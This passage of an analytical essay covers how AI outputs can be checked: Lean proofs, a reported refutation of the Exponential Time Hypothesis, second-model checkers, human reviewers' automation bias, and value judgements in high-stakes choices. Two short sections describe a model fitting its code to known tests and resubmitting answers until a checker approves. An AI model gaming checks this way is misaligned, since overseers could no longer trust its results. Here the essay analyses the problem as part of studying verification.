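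In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. His objection has some merit, but Lean is an unusually good authority because anyone can run the check again with a different kernel. Mathematicians who read proofs for themselves also make mistakes. Three of OpenAI's papers without Lean code have already been retracted over a sign error.

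### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, OpenAI released a proof that shows both what Lean can settle and what is left to people. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which starts with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. A proposed setting can be checked by reading down the list, but there are 2ⁿ settings to search.

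In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some constant c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the hardest cases. OpenAI's AI found a faster method. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, it is at most

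2^(K · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where K is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero. Whatever c is, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended result and found the statement correct for this weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Someone who relies only on Lean can therefore believe that ETH is false, but needs other evidence for the exact running time in the paper.

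The proof also does not make the method useful. Szeider calculated that the method amounts to trying every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis, and that its failure does not make them false. Those results have lost their support, and Lean's check of the proof does not show whether they are true.

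The first version was also very hard to follow. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that Impagliazzo called it completely unreadable. The outside experts advising OpenAI prepared a clearer version before the release. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs that did not aim for the best bound. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an elementary 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively.

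A reader who works through one of these proofs no longer has to trust Lean or OpenAI. But people had good reason to believe the result some time before most of them could explain it. Fortnow considered it safe to assume the hypothesis was false before he had verified any proof himself. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to help turn them into something people understand.

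Some arguments are still awkward to put into Lean. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of showing that a program that combines a few fast operations is itself fast. This is too obvious to mention on paper but very complicated to formalise. AI is quickly making this easier, and OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of the results Fortnow had in mind before he published the post. Outside mathematics, the statement is often harder to write than the proof; nobody has a formal definition of a safe drug or a good research plan, for example.

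### Checks that cover less

Software comes closest to mathematics in how well answers can be checked, because a computer can run a program and test the result. Suppose a model writes a program to sort lists of numbers, and the test confirms only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. A better test also confirms that the output contains the same numbers as the input, but it still covers only the lists that somebody tried, and it doesn't check speed or security. If the model had access to the tests, its code may work only on those lists. A proof can cover every possible list, as it does for con-leche, but only for properties that people have stated exactly.

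If a model predicts that certain molecules will block a protein involved in a disease, chemists need a laboratory to check the prediction. They can make the molecules and measure whether they block the protein. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that nature does not try to deceive scientists, though measurements can be noisy.

Noise in a test matters a great deal when most proposals are bad. Suppose that 10 molecules out of 1,000 work, and that the laboratory test detects 90% of those but also wrongly passes 5% of the others. About 9 good molecules and 50 bad ones will pass, so only about 15% of the molecules that pass work. If the chemists repeat the test on those, and its errors are independent, about 8 good molecules and 2 or 3 bad ones will remain. But if the bad molecules passed because of a chemical property that always causes a false positive, repeating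 the test won't remove them. Even a perfect test would show only that a molecule blocks the protein in a dish. Clinical trials are needed to find out whether it helps patients and what else it does to them.

People may be unable to check a forecast until it is too late for the check to help. For example, a doctor using the model that predicted ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment will have to wait up to ten years to find out whether today's patient survives, and by then the treatments may have changed. Even then, the outcome reveals little about whether the forecast was right, since a patient whose chance of survival really was 70% may still die. Developers can test the model on past patients, but they then need a reason to think that new patients will be similar.

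Some judgements have no agreed standard even in hindsight. Experts can say whether a research question is important or a compromise is fair, but no later measurement will settle their disagreements, and even when they agree, they may all have made the same mistake.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These results are early, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. But the gap has a plausible explanation. Developers can give a model millions of practice attempts when a program can score the answers, but not when a panel of experts has to judge each one.

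If the gap is real, a model's successes in mathematics are weak evidence about its judgement on open-ended questions. Moving from mathematics to open-ended questions is a distribution shift, and people have fewer ways to notice when the model performs worse there.

### When checking becomes the slow step

Suppose a piece of work takes six hours to produce and two hours to check. If AI cuts production to one hour, the whole job takes three hours instead of eight, and checking is two thirds of it. Even with a faster AI, the job can't take less than two hours unless checking also gets faster.

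Mathematics has the same problem despite Lean. Friedman reports on Proofs and Prompts that, according to OpenAI, its models spent an average of three hours on each of the 722 results. 许 reports that the experts studying the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis plan to hold a review meeting online before the end of 2026 and another in person in 2027. Running a checker can also be a burden. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project blogger to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

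### A second model as checker

One way to speed up checking is to have another model do it. Whether its approval adds any evidence depends on how often it approves wrong answers. Suppose the first model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and the second approves 95% of the right ones. The table shows how much evidence the second model's approval then adds.

| Wrong answers that the second model approves | Approved answers that are right |
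|---|---|
| 20% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 94.5% |
| 80% | 91.4% |
| 95% | 90.0% |

In the last row, the second model approves right and wrong answers equally often, so its approval adds nothing to the 90% the user started with. This can happen even if the second model is very capable, because two models may make the same mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, most of the models failed the same spatial question, and any of them might have approved another's wrong answer. Lean's checkers had this problem in July. One checker, lean4lean, had copied part of its design from the official kernel, and de Moura reports that it inherited the same bug.

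A second model is most useful for checking an answer when it has information or methods that the first did not use. It might run a program the first model wrote, look up the original source of a quotation, or redo a calculation by another method without seeing the first answer. Developers should also measure how many wrong answers the second model approves, using similar questions whose answers they already know. This is harder for open-ended work, where they may have no such questions.

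The checker's measured error rate can be misleading if the first model keeps revising its answer until the checker approves. Suppose the checker approves a wrong answer 20% of the time. If the first model submits ten different wrong answers, and the checker's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that it will approve at least one. The same problem can arise in training if developers reward a model whenever the checker approves.

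A second model is more useful when people ask it for objections they can verify. If it provides a list that a sorting program sorts wrongly, anyone can confirm the fault by running the program on that list, however unreliable the second model is. If it finds no fault, there is no such test to run, and the user needs to know how often it misses faults.

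## Do people judge better than learned models, and do they catch the models' mistakes?

A second model may share the first one's mistakes, so many organisations want a person to check the answers instead. The sceptic would leave high-stakes design choices to people altogether. Both proposals depend on how well people judge, which psychologists have been measuring since at least the 1950s.

The sceptic's complaints about learned models also apply to people. A doctor has seen a finite number of patients, and for the reasons Hume gave, this cannot guarantee anything about the next one. Doctors also can't fully trace how they reach a diagnosis. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Hill,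 in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. AI systems that make decisions are no more opaque than people who make them.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

Hill rejects the second step. One reason to doubt it is that engineers can redesign a program but not a brain, so it may make sense to hold the program to a higher standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations.

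The comparison still weakens the sceptic's case, because finite experience and opacity are not reasons to prefer people if people have the same limitations. But it doesn't show that people and models are equally accurate, or that their errors follow the same pattern. Suppose three doctors each get 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Three identical copies of a model that is also right 80% of the time would make the same mistakes, so their majority would still be right only 80% of the time. Real doctors gain less than this from voting, because they learn from the same textbooks and so share some errors. A hospital can also hold a doctor responsible for a mistake, which is relevant to who should decide but doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

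### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes included academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only some of the information the experts had but were more accurate in almost every case, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

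The best-known later test is a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Grove and others in 2000. It covered 136 studies that compared clinicians with formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians.

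Inconsistency explains much of the gap. An expert who sees the same case twice may give two different answers, while a formula gives the same answer every time. In a 1970 study of this effect, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the 11 test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they predicted.

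This seems paradoxical, since a formula fitted only to a clinician's judgements has no other source of knowledge. To see how it can happen, write a clinician's rating as

J = S + e,

where S is the part that follows consistently from the test scores and e is random variation from mood, tiredness and so on. If e has nothing to do with S or the true diagnosis, then the correlation between J and the diagnosis is the correlation for S multiplied by

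√(Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(e))).

If a third of the variance in the ratings is random, the multiplier is √(2/3), or 0.82, so a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.41. The formula approximates S and leaves out both e and any real insight that a weighted sum of scores can't express. In Goldberg's study, though, the clinicians evidently lost more from the noise than they gained from such insights.

The more recent *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* had a less clear result. Clinicians predicted whether patients who injured themselves would stop. They were right 63% of the time and a learned model 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model did not improve it. The study also found no evidence that clinicians were more accurate when they were more confident, or that they improved as they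 treated more patients.

### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts have remarkable intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care units who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't at first say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of them not yet in the medical literature.

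Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting it:

- **The surroundings are regular.** There must be stable links between signs the expert can observe and what happens next.
- **The expert has had the chance to learn these links.** This takes long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

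The nurses met both conditions, because infected babies show early signs and the nurses soon found out whether a baby was ill. Picking individual shares doesn't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet it either. In a study Philip Tetlock published in 2005, highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

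Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. The same problem arises with learned models when their predictions change the cases they are later tested on.

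An expert may meet the conditions for one task but not another, even within the same job. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. People are also poor at telling which of their intuitions come from skill, so an expert's confidence is weak evidence of accuracy.

These conditions count against the sceptic's conclusion. Someone who decides whether to release a new kind of system makes few such decisions, each different from the last, and may learn of a mistake only years later. Kahneman and Klein's account gives no reason to expect this person's intuition to be accurate. Nor does Meehl's research show that a formula would do better. Kahneman and Klein say that a useful formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change much. A company with 20 past releases may have none of these.

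### Doctors and language models

Meehl's formulas worked from a short list of scores, but a language model can read a description of a patient and suggest a diagnosis. Two randomised trials used the same kind of written cases to compare doctors alone, doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the earlier one, a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 doctors with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and criticise both. The table gives median scores for the 2024 trial and average scores for the 2026 one, in per cent.

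| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| 2026, doctor answers first | 75 | 82 | 87 |
| 2026, AI answers first | 75 | 85 | 87 |

In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to the doctors' scores, although the model alone scored much higher than they did. The design in the 2026 trial helped the doctors considerably, but they still did no better than the model alone. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

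Other studies find that AI does better than doctors on written cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got an emergency diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. Some of the larger gaps come from unfair comparisons. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, but those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

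Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which details to write down. For this reason, Everett and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real consultations. But the trial took place in the winter of 2024–25, and today's models would probably score higher on their own than GPT-4 did.

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method of reading each scan twice. The AI also reduced the reading work by 44%. No more cancers came to light between screenings than with the usual method, so the lighter workload does not seem to have led to more missed cancers. This is strong evidence for AI-supported screening, but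 the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

### What a reviewer has to achieve

A reviewer can improve a model's accuracy by correcting its wrong answers, or reduce it by changing right answers to wrong ones. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and m the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The accuracy after review is

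a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than a only if

m < c(1 − a)/a.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's errors. If the model is right 80% of the time, review improves accuracy as long as the reviewer makes fewer than 12.5% of the right answers wrong. If the model is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. A reviewer who improves results today may therefore worsen them when a better model arrives, even if the reviewer is equally skilled.

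*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers scored 69%. For every 100 reviews, they rejected four more right answers than wrong ones. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

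Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people with AI did better on average than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a little harsh, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high, and outside an experiment nobody may know in advance which of the two is better.

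Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

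In the new analysis, AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage and used a second AI from a different model family for wider checks, so it warns that the AIs may have made similar mistakes. The main result is more believable because it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, which suggests that they were doing more than copying its answers.

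### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. In a study that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones fell from 82% to 46%, so experience gives limited protection. The experimenters made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a real product would make, so these numbers don't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

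People can also miss a problem because a tool didn't flag it. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

These errors may have less to do with machines than the name suggests. The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Training may not be enough to prevent the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less well when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it didn't test whether the training reduced the problem.

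People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice from a program, which researchers call algorithm aversion. One common explanation is that people lose faith in a program after an error they would forgive in a colleague. According to a synopsis by epocrates, a medical information service, this aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert people. In the formula above, automation bias lowers c because the reviewer lets errors through, and algorithm aversion raises m because the reviewer overrules right answers. The same person can do both, trusting the program on some cases and distrusting it on others for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

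In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why these problems can get worse as machines improve. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and someone who no longer does the job loses the practice needed to take over. If a model makes one mistake in 1,000 answers, a reviewer who reads 50 answers a day will see a mistake about once a month.

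Early evidence from colonoscopy suggests that doctors may lose skill after they start working with AI. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In the three months before this, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations without AI. In the three months after, they found one in only 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI. The study only compared the two periods, so the patients or the season may account for some of the fall. It also doesn't show that any loss of skill is permanent.

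### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who isn't sure can ask a colleague or refuse to sign off. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to withhold an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

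The researchers chose questions that StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. In experiment 1a, only some participants could ask the model for help. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so in experiment 1b participants who asked for help saw one of three recorded wrong answers. Experiment 2 added payments for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. All participants also reported how confident they were. In experiment 3, the researchers dropped the confidence question and reminded people of the payments each time. In experiment 4, participants saw the advice without asking for it.

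The table shows the percentage of questions that participants declined to answer and the percentage they got right.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2, no money | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2, money | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3, no money | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3, money | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
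| 4, no money | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4, money | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

When no money was involved, access to AI reduced the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across experiments 2 to 4. Participants with AI also got fewer questions right in total, so bad guesses on questions they would otherwise have declined can't fully explain the drop. Some participants must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. Those with AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, their average confidence was 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

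Money made people more careful. They asked for advice less often in experiments 2 and 3, and those with AI got more answers right in all three experiments that offered money. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence of this. The money did not come close to undoing the effect of the AI. Based on the figures for experiment 3, participants without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, while those with AI lost about 6 cents.

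The researchers picked questions the model would get wrong, so the study does not measure the net effect of using AI in ordinary life. Someone with a chatbot that is usually right about films would get more answers right by following it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was too unreliable for the fall in "I don't know" answers to be sensible delegation. This is too strong, because the participants didn't know how the questions had been picked. If chatbots had usually given them good answers before, it was reasonable to expect another one. The experiments do show that people often fail to notice when a tool is unreliable on a particular question, and reviewers need to notice this.

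It is also unclear whether people would give up "I don't know" so readily in their own profession, or with more than 10 cents at stake. All five experiments used the same six film questions.

### When review adds accuracy

Reviewers can catch more errors if they reach their own answer before seeing the model's, because they can then recheck the cases where the two disagree. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw an AI's suggestions. Each doctor corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, though the doctors sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

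In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first chose better diagnoses and next steps than doctors who answered first. Seeing the AI's answer first may have drawn doctors towards it, which helps when the AI is usually right. The doctor's answer also influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers before giving their own.

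Independent answers can be valuable even if nobody discusses them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone. This was because people and AI tended to make different mistakes.

People also make different mistakes from a model when they have information that it lacks. A doctor may notice that a patient is struggling to breathe when the notes mention only a cough. Dividing the work may help for a similar reason. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the team warns that other differences between the experiments may explain this.

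Reviewers need time to use what they know. A reviewer can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI helped in screening but not in the 2024 trial of written cases, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. In a 2025 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer to make them. A hospital that introduces AI to save time may therefore lose some of the benefit if it gives doctors less time per patient.

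Feedback lets reviewers learn when the model tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), though the data were also consistent with no benefit. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so the difference may have other causes. But explanations plausibly help more when people can find out whether similar ones lead to right answers.

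A doctor who reviews one case at a time can tell that an alert is wrong, but measuring how often a program fails requires records from many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

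Catching a mistake only helps if the reviewer can refuse the model's answer, and a formal right to refuse may not be enough. Sánchez points out that the law is unsettled, but doctors could be liable both for following wrong advice from an AI and for rejecting right advice. He supports a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system made it. Once the right diagnoses were known, a hospital could use these records to estimate how many errors its reviewers correct and how many right answers they reject.

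## Who should make high-stakes design choices?

A hospital can work out how often its doctors wrongly overrule a program, because the right diagnosis often becomes clear soon afterwards. High-stakes design choices, which the sceptic would leave to people, rarely provide such quick feedback.

A video service has to choose what its recommendation program should aim at. If engineers train it to maximise viewing time, they may not learn for years how this has affected viewers. The maker of a melanoma detector has to decide how many cancers the detector may miss in exchange for fewer false alarms. An AI developer has to decide whether a new model is safe to release, and if it lets people download the model, it can't take the copies back.

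### Comparing expected losses

Suppose a wrong decision costs £1 million. A tool makes the decision for almost nothing, and tests show that it is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. A human expert charges £500 and is wrong 0.2% of the time.

| Who decides | Expected loss from errors | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | at most £1,000 | £0 | at most £1,000 |
| Expert | £2,000 | £500 | £2,500 |

The expert would be the better choice only if the tool's error rate were above 0.25%. If an error cost £10 million, the tool would still be the better choice, with a total of £10,000 compared with £20,500 for the expert. High stakes are a reason to choose whichever makes fewer errors, which in this example is the tool.

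The company could also pay the expert to review the tool's decisions. At the 0.1% error rate, the expert would have to prevent at least half of the tool's errors, and add none, to be worth the £500. An expert who caught every error but also changed one right decision in 2,000 to a wrong one would bring no net benefit.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The 0.1% limit, which takes about 3,000 error-free trials to establish, applies only to decisions like those in the test. A tool that has judged only 20 past releases, all of them correctly, could still be wrong 14% of the time, with an expected loss of £140,000. A committee of experts that judged the same 20 releases correctly would have an equally good record, so the calculation would not show which to trust, and the company would need other evidence.

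A method with an excellent record can also fail in new surroundings. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. Oil polarises light far more strongly, so dragonflies often land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Irreversible errors also take away the option of trying something on a small scale first. Suppose a trial release costs £300 and reveals half of the tool's errors while the company can still undo them cheaply. The expected loss, including the cost of the trial, falls from £1,000 to about £800. If nobody can undo the errors, the trial only adds £300 to the expected loss, and it may be better to wait for more evidence or not to release the tool.

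Averages can also hide the risk of ruin. Over 1,000 independent decisions, a tool with an error rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of making at least one error, and a human expert with an error rate of 0.2% has an 86% chance. A large insurer could absorb the loss from one error, but a small company might go bankrupt. The risk of an irreversible loss is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself favour people over tools.

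The calculation also assumes that testers notice every error. If they notice only 40% of the tool's errors, the limit on its error rate is 0.25% instead of 0.1%, and the tool loses its advantage. If they notice only 10%, the expected loss could be £10,000. The expert's error rate needs the same correction if people overlook the expert's errors too, so the correction favours the expert only if the tool's errors are harder to spot than the expert's.

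### How much evidence is enough?

One argument for human decisions is that somebody has to judge how much risk of error is acceptable, and that this is a moral judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues as follows:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis.
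3. So scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

We should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they thought that level of confidence was high enough, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

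Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first step, arguing that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine has a 99.5% chance of containing no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet who inoculates monkeys but not for a doctor who inoculates children. A scientist who simply "accepted" the batch would have to ignore one of them.

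Jeffrey's proposal suggests dividing the work so that people say how bad each kind of error is and learned models supply the probabilities. The spam filter already works this way if its user sets the threshold for junking a message.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right, and that accepting it is again a value judgement. This reply is not very convincing, because a scientist can give a rough probability without treating it as settled.

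Douglas gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that value judgements enter before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides twice, and each of the three examinations found a different number of tumours. In the last one, in 1990, seven pathologists could not readily agree and settled cases by majority vote.

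A pathologist who counts every borderline case as harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, which exposes the public to more of it. Counting every borderline case as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry then pays for unnecessary regulation. The 1990 examination led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

Hiding from the pathologists which rats received dioxin would help, but it wasn't fully possible here because the slides from the two higher doses also showed recognisable liver damage. Other stages of the research involved similar choices, such as how strict to make the statistical test. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. A larger study reduces both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million. With only 50 rats at each dose, the Dow study could not have detected a dose that gave cancer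 to an extra 1% of them.

Some philosophers say that scientists can leave all such consequences to the people who use their results. Douglas answers that those people cannot weigh risks they never hear about. For example, a regulator who sees only the final tumour count doesn't know how the pathologists treated the borderline cases.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, similarly argues that people who build learned models to sort cases into two classes have to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error during training. Suppose one cancer detector misses 2 cancers and raises 100 false alarms in a group of patients, while another misses 6 and raises 20. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the second detector is better, with a total harm of 80 instead of 120. If it is fifty times as bad, the first is better, with 200 instead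 of 320, so the data alone can't determine which detector to build.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, warns that some arguments of this kind are too quick to conclude that moral or political values must determine which rule to choose when the data don't. A learning method can also have a mathematical justification. He still agrees that engineers can't avoid value judgements when they put these methods into practice.

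People can still set the values and delegate much of the rest if they know where the value judgements are. The pathologists could have reported two results, one counting every borderline case as cancer and one counting none. Their disagreement would matter only if the two results led to different regulations, and the regulator would then know that there was a choice to make. A learned model could easily repeat such an analysis with many different settings. The approach works less well for a long research project, which may involve thousands of small judgements that nobody has listed.

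These arguments support giving the decision about acceptable risk to someone with the authority to weigh public health against industry's costs. Neither a pathologist nor a learned model has that authority merely by being accurate. The arguments don't show that people should do the technical work, since the pathologists who disagreed were people.

### What accuracy cannot justify

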